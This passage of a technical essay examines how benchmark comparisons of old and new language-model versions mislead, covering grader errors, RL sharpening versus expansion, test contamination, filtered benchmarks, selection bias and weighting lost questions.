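Even when the answer key is correct, the grader may mark a correct answer wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues submitted MATH's own reference solutions to the LM Evaluation Harness, a widely used program from the research group EleutherAI, and it marked only about 70% of them as correct. They worked with its developers to fix the error in August 2025. With such a grader, a model could lose questions just by changing how it writes its answers. Comparing an old score from before the fix with a new score from after it would produce the opposite error, showing gains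 that have nothing to do with the model.

### Changed habits

A model may be able to approach a question in several ways, and training can change which one it tries first. Nguyen and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-Math, which solves some problems by writing code and others by reasoning in words. On the training problems, reasoning in words worked better at first, so training reinforced it and solutions in code became steadily rarer. On the Minerva problems, however, code had been more accurate, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute some of the model's losses there to the switch. The model may still be able to write the code, and if so, a prompt that asks for it would recover some of the lost questions.

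The best-known dispute about a supposed loss of ability also arose from a changed habit. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, published by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou in July 2023, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. They asked each version whether 500 numbers were prime. Accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had become much worse.

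Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* that all 500 numbers were prime. On such a test, a model that always answers "prime" would score 100% and one that always answers "composite" would score zero, although neither can tell prime numbers from composite ones. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On a test of only composite numbers, the same update would have looked like a huge improvement.

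Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with equal numbers of primes and composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. They attributed part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The 84% is hard to reconcile with a March version that called nearly every number prime, so it is unclear how well GPT-4 could originally recognize primes. The balanced test suggests that GPT-4 lost some useful ability, but far less than the original 95-point drop implied.

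## Is a newly solved question a new ability?

A gained question is ambiguous, like a lost one, because the old model may have been unable to solve it, or may solve it occasionally and have failed on the attempt that was scored. Training sharpens a model if it raises the solve rate on questions the old version sometimes solved, and expands it if the new version solves questions the old version failed in every one of a stated number of attempts.

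### Sharpening and expansion

If the old model solves a geometry question in 5% of its attempts and the new model solves it in 80%, the improvement is sharpening. In 128 attempts, the old model would typically solve the question about six times, and it would have about a 1 in 700 chance of failing every time. If the old model instead fails an algebra question in all 128 attempts and the new model solves it in 30% of its attempts, the improvement counts as expansion.

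With one attempt per model, both questions can appear as "gained", but the geometry question is more likely to. The probability that the old model fails it and the new model solves it is 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, compared with about 30% for the algebra question. A list of gained questions will therefore consist mostly of sharpened ones unless expansion is much more common than sharpening.

For most users, sharpening is as useful as a new ability. Someone with the old model would need 59 attempts at the geometry question for a 95% chance of at least one right answer, and would then have to find it among the wrong ones. A programmer can do that by running good tests, but a patient with a medical question has no similar way to check. The difference between sharpening and a new ability matters more for predicting the results of further training. If a training method only sharpens, its gains run out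 once the model reliably solves everything it used to solve occasionally.

The old model may be able to solve the algebra question even though it failed all 128 attempts. A model with a solve rate of 2.3% would fail every attempt about 5% of the time, so the failures show only, with 95% confidence, that the old model's solve rate is below about 2.3%. A model with a solve rate of 1% would fail all 128 attempts 28% of the time. If that were the old model's true rate, the rise to 30% would be sharpening, not expansion. More attempts lower the bound, to about 0.2% after 1,408 straight failures, but never to zero. Even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so a claim of expansion means little without the number of attempts.

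### The case that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens

The training procedure is one reason to expect sharpening. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers rewards correct solutions that the model produces, so a problem the model never solves earns no reward. If the model makes eight attempts each time a problem comes up in training, a common setting, and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, about a third of these visits include a correct solution. With a 0.1% chance per attempt, fewer than 1% of visits do, and the chance that the model has been rewarded even once after 20 visits is only about 15%.

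Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, code and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of olympiad problems, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average solve rate from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts from 69.1% to 63.9%.

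They also listed the problems that each model could solve at all. Out of 30 problems from the 2024 AIME competition, the untrained model solved 23. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others, so it gained none and lost four. On a block of about 50 programming problems, another untrained model solved 23 and its trained version solved 20, gaining one and losing four.

With only four losses and no gains, the exact p-value is 0.125, so the AIME list is better evidence that gains are rare than that training removed the model's ability to solve those four questions. The same pattern across many models and benchmarks is stronger evidence.

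Lucky guesses could also inflate the untrained model's count. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest remaining ones. The untrained model had solved seven of these in fewer than 5% of attempts. One was ambiguous, and five of the other six had at least one solution with sound reasoning. The trained model had such a solution for four out of six. Guessing inflates both counts a little, but it does not explain why the untrained model solves more.

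#### Finishing, reliability and reach

A model can also score higher because it finishes more of its answers before the length limit. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, separated this effect from the others in 20 published models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each was trained with reinforcement learning, starting from a model that already reasoned at length. Yang gave each model, before and after this training, eight attempts at each problem and split the change in accuracy into three parts.

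Reach is the part closest to expansion. It is what the new model scores on problems where the old model finished all eight attempts and got them all wrong, minus what the old model scores on problems where the new model did the same. The subtraction removes gains that are matched by equal losses, including most of those due to luck.

On the remaining problems, accuracy is the share of attempts that finish multiplied by the share of finished attempts that are right. The change in accuracy therefore splits into

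finishing = change in share finished × new accuracy when finished

reliability = old share finished × change in accuracy when finished

Suppose the old model finishes 70% of its attempts and is right in 80% of those, for an accuracy of 56%. The new model finishes 90% and is right in 85% of those, for an accuracy of 76.5%. Of the 20.5-point gain, 0.20 × 0.85, or 17 points, comes from finishing more attempts, and 0.70 × 0.05, or 3.5 points, comes from being right more often in finished attempts. Most of the gain would disappear if the old model were allowed longer answers.

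At tight limits of about 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing made up 82% of the changes Yang measured. At the limits used in each model's own training, the average gain on physics problems was 1.7 points from finishing, 2.6 from reliability and 0.3 from reach. Reach did not exceed 2.1 points for any model on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang checked 144 cases in which the new model solved a physics problem that the old model had failed in eight completed attempts, and only five held up. The old model got 56 more attempts at each of 121 cases and solved 87 of them. For 22 of the other 34, it was no longer true that only the new model solved the problem when both models answered again. Another nine differed only in the form of the answer, such as an option letter, which left three. Reading the 23 cases that got no new attempts added two more.

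Failing all eight attempts at a question shows only that the old model's solve rate on it is probably below 31%, so it is unsurprising that most of the new solves were within the old model's reach. The extra attempts make this result convincing.

The definition of reach also excludes some possible new abilities. If the old model never solves a problem but runs out of tokens on even one of its eight attempts, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. These problems account for about a tenth of the gain in models whose predecessors usually finished, and about a third in the others. Even with 64,000 tokens, the old models solved fewer than half of the ones that the new models got right. Counting these problems as unsolved by the old models would raise reach above two points only for ProRL v2, where it would be 6.7 points.

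#### Problems that become unreachable

Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters and gave it 320 attempts at each of 150 new puzzles at several points in training. Between steps 50 and 275, its average solve rate rose from 5.1% to 28.5%, but the number of puzzles it solved at least once fell from 91 to 58. All 58 were among the original 91, so the model lost 33 puzzles and gained none.

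Luck does not explain the losses. The later model failed all 33 lost puzzles again in up to 2,048 attempts each. It solved all 33 comparison puzzles, chosen from those it had retained, within 64 attempts.

However, the comparison is between two stages of one training run, and the result depends on which stage is the starting point. Zhou and Li started at step 50 because the untrained model almost never wrote its answers in the required format. Within 256 attempts, the untrained model solved 22.8% of the puzzles, the model at step 50 solved 59.6%, and the model at step 275 solved 38.5%. The same run would look like an expansion of ability if it were measured from the untrained model, although much of the early rise probably came from learning the format.

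Answer format also affects the count of 33 losses. In the 320 attempts at each of these puzzles, the later model never gave an answer the grader could read, so the count mixes puzzles it couldn't solve with puzzles it didn't answer in the right format.

A further experiment suggests that much of the ability survived. Zhou and Li took the later model's failed attempts at the lost puzzles, cut them off where it was about to try again, and supplied the first number and operation of a possible solution, such as "4 ×". The model then reached a valid solution 23% of the time, and 12% of the time when they supplied no arithmetic. A model can fail 2,048 times in a row and still solve the problem with a little help, so repeated unaided attempts may underestimate what it can do.

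### The case for expansion

Training can enable a model to solve new problems even when its pass@256 falls. The change in pass@256 is a net figure, like any score difference, so it hides these gains if the model loses the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times. They tracked test problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training. Meanwhile, a growing number of problems that the untrained model could solve became unsolvable, and these eventually outnumbered the newly solvable ones.

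In their explanation, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If at least one succeeds, the estimated solve rate is at least 12.5%, which makes a success within 256 attempts practically certain. Further training on that problem can raise its solve rate but can barely raise its pass@256. It also keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already favors, which makes rarer ones less likely. By this account, most of the training is wasted or harmful if the aim is to solve more problems at least once.

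To test this, Yuan and colleagues trained a version of the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the untrained model's on difficult benchmarks. Versions trained only on problems with more successes tended to score below the untrained model. The first version had no correct solutions to learn from, so its training worked only by making wrong answers less likely.

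This is good evidence that the usual decline is not inevitable, but it doesn't show that every newly solved problem was previously beyond the model's ability. A model that solves a problem in 5% of attempts will fail eight in a row 66% of the time, so the selected problems included many that the model could already solve occasionally. The improvement may partly come from making rare solutions more common instead of losing them.

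The gains from their full method, which gives most weight to problems with few successes, were also uneven. Pass@256 rose from 53.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, but that is only three of 30 problems. On the other three benchmarks, the gains ranged from zero to 0.4 points. They ran each method only once. The difference from ordinary training is clearer. One standard method lowered pass@256 on OlympiadBench from 78.5% to 68.7%, while theirs left it unchanged.

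Other models have improved in both average solve rate and pass@64. Zhou and Li tested successive versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on six mathematics benchmarks. The last stage of its training, reinforcement learning, raised the average solve rate from 50.8% to 61.3% and pass@64 from 78.4% to 82.8%. A Qwen model of the same size, trained by reinforcement learning without OLMo-3's earlier stages, gained 13 points in solve rate but only 0.6 points in pass@64.

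The software company Databricks also argues for expansion in *KARL* (2026), a report on an agent that searches large document collections, and concludes that reinforcement learning generalizes beyond sharpening. Training on two kinds of search task also improved the agent on four kinds it had not trained on. Improvement on unfamiliar tasks is valuable, but it does not by itself prove that the agent gained a new ability, because training can also make a model do more reliably what it already did occasionally on those tasks.

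### An unchanged model also "expands"

Expansion is usually measured by taking the problems that the old model failed on every attempt and calculating the share that the new model solves at least once. Xu and colleagues also tested this statistic by comparing an unchanged model with itself. They gave the untrained Qwen3-8B two rounds of 128 attempts at each of 60 AIME problems. It failed 25 problems on every attempt in the first round, then solved seven of those in the second, an expansion rate of 28% with no training between rounds.

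Regression to the mean can also make a newly solved problem look like a new ability. A model that solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts has a 47% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, so it can easily miss the problem in one round and solve it in the next.

Eleven evaluations of the untrained model gave 110 ordered comparisons, with an average expansion rate of 17.6% and a range of 0% to 36.4%. The version trained on its own correct solutions scored 32.0%, and three runs of the version trained on its own majority answers scored 36.4%, 16.7% and 19.2%. All four results fall within the range seen without training. Only the version trained on a larger model's solutions (distillation) was clearly above that range, at 54.5% to 66.7%.

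#### Why two successes are not enough

Each of the seven false expansions rested on a single success in 128 attempts. One fix is to require two successes, which would have cut the false rate in that comparison from seven out of 25 to zero.

But a problem with a solve rate of 1% still has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts, and a 37% chance of being solved at least twice in the next 128. Over all 110 comparisons, the two-success rule gave an average false expansion rate of 5.8%, and the highest rate was 13.6%. In one run of the majority-answer version, one problem out of 21 (4.8%) met the rule. An unchanged model would produce about the same rate, so this result doesn't show a real expansion.

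Requiring five successes lowers the false rate to 0.3% but excludes any problem that the new model solves in fewer than 4% of its attempts. The right threshold depends on the benchmark, since the two-success rule had a false rate of 12.8% on MATH-500.

The number of repeated evaluations also affects how reliable the estimated false rate is. With only four evaluations of the untrained model, the estimate for the two-success rule could range from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four of the eleven the researchers used. They needed nine for every estimate to fall within two percentage points of the figure from all eleven.

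#### The pooled test

Xu and colleagues replaced the threshold with the pooled test described earlier, which compares a trained model's 128 attempts at each problem with all 1,408 of the untrained model's attempts. This test avoids classifying a problem as "unsolved" because of 128 unlucky attempts, and it uses the same baseline for every trained model.

The table shows how many problems improved reliably, grouped by how often the untrained model solved them in 1,408 attempts. Where there were several training runs, it lists each separately.

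| Training data | Never solved (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own majority answers, 3 runs | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Own correct solutions, 1 run | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Larger model's solutions, 3 runs | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |

Distillation improved eight to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in each run, while self-training never improved more than two. This gap is too large and consistent to be luck. A regression that allowed for distillation's larger overall gain still found an additional improvement on these problems for distillation, but no clear one for self-training, so the gap is not just a side effect of the overall gain. If anything, the comparison understates distillation's improvement, because many of the distilled model's answers hit the length limit.

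The ten problems that the untrained model never solved are the best candidates for expansion, and there the result is inconclusive. Counting a problem once if any run improved it, distillation improved five and self-training two. The p-value is 0.35. With only ten problems, five against none would have been significant (p = 0.03), but a difference of three is not. (The paper also states that no self-trained model solved any of these ten problems more than once in 128 attempts. This conflicts with the two improvements it counts, because a single success is not enough to pass the test.)

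Small improvements could also have gone undetected. The test has an 80% chance of detecting improvement on a never-solved problem only if the new solve rate is at least 2.4%. A self-trained model whose solve rate rose from practically zero to 1% would usually look unchanged. That gain would hardly matter to a user who makes one attempt, but it could matter for further training, because reinforcement learning can begin to reward a solution that appears once in 100 attempts.

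### What could reconcile the two sides

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of attempts. Yang called a problem unsolved after eight failures and then checked a sample with more attempts. Yuan and colleagues used 256 attempts, and Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024. Suppose training raises a solve rate from 0.3% to 20%. A study with 128 attempts would miss the old model's ability 68% of the time and report expansion, while a study with 1,024 attempts would find at least one success 95% of the time and report the same change as sharpening.

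Timing also explains part of the difference between studies' results. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, the models became able to solve most of the new problems early in training, and the losses accumulated later. In the Countdown run, the model also solved many more puzzles at step 50 than before training, then lost a third of them. A study that compares only the first and last versions of a model would miss early gains that were later lost, and one that stops early would miss the later losses.

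Repeated sharpening could also add up to expansion. If training raises a solve rate from 0.1% to 1%, the model earns rewards for that solution more often, which can raise the rate to 10% and then to 80%. No single step creates a solution from nothing, yet the final model dependably solves a problem that the original would usually fail even with 128 attempts. A rare solution may also disappear if it goes unrewarded for long enough. The outcome would then depend on how many attempts the model makes during training and which problems it trains on, as Yuan and colleagues found.

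Whether a model gains a new ability also depends on where its training data comes from. A model that learns only from its own attempts must find a solution before it can learn it, while a distilled model can copy another model's methods, including ones it would almost never have found itself. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems than the original at every number of attempts they tried, unlike the versions trained by reinforcement learning. This agrees with the results of Xu and colleagues on rarely solved problems.

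Hints may have a similar effect. Two of the models Yang tested, QuestA and KnowRL, received partial solutions or relevant facts during reinforcement learning. They had the highest reach of the 20 models on a harder set of 671 physics problems. Yang read the 19 cases in which one of them succeeded in at least half of its attempts at a problem that the old model had failed eight times, and 13 held up. But the two models also shared training problems, so the hints may not be the reason.

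Reinforcement learning may be able to do more than these results show. In the studies that found mostly sharpening, the trained models had at most 32 billion parameters. The self-training by Xu and colleagues lasted only about 270 updates, which they describe as far shorter than the training runs behind claims of expansion. But longer training may not extend a model's reach. Among the 16 models in Yang's study with published step counts, the number of training steps had almost no correlation with reach.

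## Can a gain without losses still be false?

In case A, the new model gained 15 of 500 questions and lost none. If the two models were equally good, luck would produce a split that uneven about six times in 100,000. But several kinds of error can also produce this pattern. The new model may have memorized answers, the benchmark may contain only questions that the old model failed, or the two models may have been tested under different conditions. The developers may also have used these questions to choose or tune the new model.

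### Memorized answers

Suppose a developer trains the old model a little longer on web pages that happen to include 15 of the questions it fails, along with the answers. If nothing else changes, the new model solves the same 300 questions as before plus those 15. The table is identical to case A, even though the model has learned only those 15 answers.

In the contamination experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, putting up to ten copies of the test in the training data barely raised scores. But the same number of copies raised scores more in larger models, so ten copies may noticeably raise the score of a larger commercial model.

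To check for memorization, an analyst can reword the 15 gained questions or change their numbers, then give the new versions to both models several times. If the new model solves the new versions no more often than the old model does, it probably memorized the originals. The analyst should also reword some retained questions, because rewording can make a question harder for any model. Even without memorization, a small drop on the gained questions is normal because of regression to the mean.

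Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried this on 100 MMLU questions with six older models. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrased questions, and to 54.5% on versions that described people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But while Llama-3.3-70B fell by 13.6 points on the paraphrases, GPT-4o, which had written them, rose by 8.9. With so few questions and no clean model for comparison, the average drop could reflect memorization, harder wording or both.

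Two models should therefore be compared by the gap between their scores, not by how far each score drops. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested two models on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions with different requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Both may have dropped because the modified tasks are harder. Kimi kept most of its lead, which went from 8.0 points to 5.5, and 89 tasks are too few to tell whether that decrease is real.

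Rewording 15 questions takes little work, although somebody has to confirm that the answer key is right for each new version. The rewording check can't rule out training on paraphrases, because a model trained that way could pass it too. *LogitTrace* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which training on reworded MMLU questions raised Llama 2's score from about 50% to nearly 89%.

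Changing the sampling temperature is another easy way to look for signs of contamination. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, raising it from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about two for models with little contamination. Sampling one unlikely word can stop a model from reciting the rest of a memorized solution. The effect was weaker for short solutions, so this check would probably reveal little on a multiple-choice test with single-letter answers.

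### Fresh questions

Questions that were unpublished when training ended are a stronger check, because the model cannot have seen them in any wording. They have to be as difficult as the originals, or a lower score could just mean that they are harder. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) describes how GSM1k was matched to the older GSM8K word problems on human solve rate, number of solution steps and size of the answers.

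This check costs much more. Detecting a three-point gain would require writing 250 to 950 new questions, the range calculated earlier for cases A and B. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that questions hard enough to separate the best models require scarce experts, and that such questions cost more as models improve. Their argument relies on a theoretical model that assumes steeply rising costs, but the argument is plausible for research-level questions.

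Even questions that a model was not trained on can overstate its improvement. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. They split MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, into two halves of 125 questions and trained a model on rewritten versions of one half. Its accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the one it had not been trained on in any form, but stayed at about 28% on a related benchmark.

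In a more realistic test, they mixed 500 rewritten questions into 10,000 training examples, four for each question in the first half. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. (For one of them, part of the gap arose because the clean version got worse during training.)

Whether such a gain is false depends on the claim, because it holds on new questions of the same kind but doesn't support a claim about reasoning in general. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend adding a control benchmark that tests a related skill in a different style. If the new model improves only on the original benchmark, the improvement is probably narrow. This test requires models that score well above chance on the control, and theirs did not (random guessing would have scored about 24%). Their scores on it barely changed, but this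 is weak evidence that the skill did not carry over. On a programming benchmark, the same kind of training also raised the control score, from 55% to 67%.

Developers cannot easily filter such examples out of the training data. The researchers searched the data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least one equivalent example for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalent pairs they found.

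Outsiders usually cannot search the training data. Braun reviews the alternatives and finds that each needs something often missing. A canary string, a unique marker that reveals whether a model has trained on a file, works only if the benchmark's creators included it before publication. Statistical tests of whether a model has seen a text do little better than chance when the seen and unseen texts are truly comparable. Braun's own detector, which looks for signs of familiarity inside the model, could not identify contamination even in models deliberately trained on test questions. A negative result from a detector is therefore poor evidence that a benchmark is uncontaminated.

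### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to Python projects, and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

OpenAI looked for contamination by having GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. In one case, GPT-5.2 reproduced the repair from only a fragment of the description.

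The faulty tests made this knowledge useful. To solve one task, a model had to add a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly require. While working on it, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had such a setting. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points in total. The best published score had risen by 6.0 points in six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Leaked knowledge could account for a rise of that size, but OpenAI does not report how many of the 31 tasks earlier models had solved.

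OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. Most of the faults make tasks unfairly hard, but some tests are so weak that they let incomplete repairs pass, so a new model can gain those tasks without solving them. Finding such faults takes a lot of work. After an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, five software engineers reviewed each one, for a total of 1,430 reviews.

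Contamination is most misleading in a comparison when only the new model has it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports signs of this in Kimi K3.1 Pro and its predecessor K3. The researchers asked both models to list the instructions for 66 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents that work through a command line. K3.1 Pro listed rules that appeared only in the hidden tests on 34 tasks, and K3 did so on six. For one task, harmonizing a melody in the style of Bach, K3.1 Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the tests check, though the instructions don't mention them. The difference between the two versions is too large to explain easily by models guessing some rules from convention or by errors from the automatic judge that did the counting.

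The same study found a more obvious case in ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from Baidu. After answering a question from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, the model continued with the next test questions in order, along with their reference solutions. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval. Counting every reproduced question as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among four models. This correction is too harsh as an estimate of ability, since a model can memorize a question it could also have solved. It can also be too lenient, because a model may have memorized questions it does not reproduce.

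### Benchmarks with nothing to lose

Developers sometimes build a harder benchmark by keeping only the questions that an existing model failed. That model's recorded score on the new benchmark is zero, so its successor has no correct answers to lose.

In this example, the old model solves each of 100 questions half the time. In one run it fails about 50, and the developers keep only those. The table shows the expected results for two new models. One is the old model again, and the other is worse, with a solve rate of 40%.

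| New model | Gained / lost, all 100 questions | Gained / lost, the 50 kept | Exact p-value, the 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (solve rate 50%) | 25 / 25 | 25 / 0 | 0.00000006 |
| Worse (solve rate 40%) | 20 / 30 | 20 / 0 | 0.000002 |

Both p-values are far lower than in case A, although neither model has improved. McNemar's test assumes that each disagreement could have favored either model, but the filter has removed every question on which a disagreement could favor the old model.

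A single rerun of the old model on the kept questions, with its recorded failures discarded, provides a check. The old model will solve about 25 of the 50, the same number as the unchanged model and more than the worse one. The rerun does not remove the bias described earlier, that a set made of one model's failures favors any model with different weaknesses. Adding a random sample of questions that the old model solved would make losses possible again.

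Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified covered the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Reviewers found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Those 82 tasks are about 16% of the full benchmark but would be the majority of a "hard subset" made from the 138. A large gain on such a subset could mean that the new model has learned what the tests require.

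### Different conditions for the two models

Some changes in test conditions can add correct answers while removing almost none. For example, a higher token limit lets a model finish answers that were cut off, and it barely affects answers that already fit. If the old model hit the limit on 15 questions that it would otherwise have solved, rerunning it with a higher limit would produce case A without any new model.

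A more lenient grader has the same effect. If it accepts everything the strict grader accepted, switching to it can create gains but no losses. An analyst who scored an old model strictly and a new one loosely could mistake the added points for progress. On IFBench, for example, loose scoring adds 5.1 points to GPT-5.5's score.

Access to tools can matter just as much. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, scored coding models under two conditions that differed in access to the web and to the projects' version history, where an agent may find the published fix. Claude Opus 4.7, at its low effort setting, scored 75.9% in one condition and 72.6% in the other, a larger difference than the gain in case A. For GPT-5.5 at medium effort, the difference was only 1.1 points, so the same change in access does not affect all models equally.

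A new prompt is less likely to produce a gain without losses, because it usually gains some correct answers and loses others. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. A rewrite changed the result on roughly 3% to 20% of questions, which would be 15 to 100 questions on a 500-question benchmark. However, a prompt that only clarifies the required answer format could produce many gains and hardly any losses.

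An analyst can separate the effect of the model from the effect of the conditions by running the old model under the new model's conditions. Suppose the old model then solves 312 questions instead of 300. Of the 15-question gain, 12 came from the conditions, leaving three that can be attributed to the new model. This check requires another run of the old model, which is impossible if the vendor has retired it.

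Identical conditions can also be unfair. A shared token limit may cut off only the wordier model's answers, and a prompt that developers refined for the old model may not suit the new one. Running both models under both sets of conditions doubles the number of runs but shows whether the gain depends on which set is used. It doesn't show how either model would do with a third prompt.

### Choosing the winner on the same questions

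Developers rarely test just one candidate. Training produces many checkpoints, and each can run with many prompts. If a developer tests 20 candidates on the same 500 questions and reports only the best score, that score includes the luck that made it the highest.

Suppose all 20 are exactly as good as the old model, and each disagrees with it on 55 questions, as in case B. One candidate's net gain typically lies √55, or 7.4 questions, from zero. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so

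expected best net gain ≈ 1.87 × 7.4 ≈ 14 questions

That is 2.8 points, almost the whole gain in case B. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because all the candidates are compared with the same run of the old model, so chance variation in that run affects every comparison. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only about half of the variance was specific to each candidate, which would reduce the 14 questions to about ten.

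Choosing the luckiest of 20 candidates is a poor explanation for case A. A candidate no better than the old model has a 1 in 32,768 chance of winning all 15 disagreements, so the chance that at least one of 20 such candidates does so is at most about 0.06%.

Tuning on the lost questions is a more likely cause. Suppose the developer starts from case B, examines the 20 lost questions, and adds instructions or training examples until the model solves all of them. The table now shows 35 gained questions and none lost. If the fixes work only on those 20 questions, the new model still fails 6.7% of other questions that the old model solves. The upper limit of about 1% calculated earlier for a test without losses does not apply here, because the developer used the test questions to improve the model.

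Hu and Tang measured how much repeated selection inflates scores. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. When the set had 16 questions, final scores on it were 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 unused questions. When it had 256, the gap was one to five points. After the first round, most of the proposed rewrites were harmful. McNemar's test does not correct for this inflation, because its guarantee holds only for one candidate chosen in advance and tested on fresh questions.

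The remedy is to reserve questions that play no part in training, tuning or selection, and compare the old model with the final candidate only on those. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 reserved questions removed the average bias, but individual estimates were still off by about six points, twice the gain in case A. Detecting a gain as small as the one in case A takes hundreds of reserved questions, which the developer cannot use to improve the model. The reserved questions also stop being a fair test if the developer looks at the result, changes the model and tests on them again.

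Outsiders seldom know how many candidates a developer tried. The top score on a public leaderboard is also the best of many, which tends to inflate it. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) tested a statistical correction for this in simulations. The correction reduced the inflation, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

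## Should an update be rejected for the questions it loses?

A workable rule for accepting updates gives lost questions an explicit weight and tests each question enough times to tell real losses from luck. Rejecting every update that loses a question would block nearly all progress, because even an unchanged model loses some questions by luck when retested. Judging updates only by their net gain would let through some that break things users depend on.

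### What a loss costs

People build on what already works, so losing correct answers can do more harm than gaining the same number does good. Yan and colleagues note that an image classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and replacing it can break the parts that use its output. They say this is why companies seldom update such models despite steady research progress. Echterhoff and colleagues add that users learn what a model can do and how to work around its usual mistakes. Replacing one wrong answer with another can therefore also cause trouble, so they propose counting those changes too.

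The opposing argument is that a ban on losses would block good updates. All nine of Xu and Wu's comparisons between GPT models contained reliable losses, so a ban would have blocked every upgrade, including the six with higher scores. It would even block a rerun of the old model from the earlier example, which solves each of 100 questions half the time and so loses about 25 of them from one run to the next.

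### Putting a weight on losses

A simple decision rule multiplies the losses by a weight and accepts the update if the result is above zero:

weighted gain = gained − weight × lost

Suppose a solved task is worth $120 a year to a company, and each task that breaks also costs $60 in repairs. A loss then costs $180, which is 1.5 times the value of a gain, so the weight is 1.5. For a new customer with nothing to break, the weight is 1, and the weighted gain equals the ordinary net gain.

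| | Case A | Case B | Case C | Old model run again (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gained / lost | 15 / 0 | 35 / 20 | 65 / 50 | 25 / 25 |
| Weighted gain, weight 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Weighted gain, weight 1.5 | 15 | 5 | −10 | −12.5 |
| Weighted gain, weight 2 | 15 | −5 | −35 | −25 |
| Highest acceptable weight | no limit | 1.75 | 1.3 | 1 |

Case A passes whatever weight a loss is given relative to a gain. Case B passes if that weight is below 1.75, and case C only if it is below 1.3.

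The last column shows that the rule penalizes a new model for chance losses that the old model would also have on a rerun. At a weight of 2, case B scores −5 and fails, but a rerun of the old model would score −25. A new model that solves the 100 toss-ups 65% of the time and otherwise matches the old one would also fail, with an expected score of −2.5, although it is no worse on any question. An analyst can avoid this penalty by counting only reliable changes, or by comparing the weighted gain with that of a rerun of the old model.

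### From PowerPlay to SAGE

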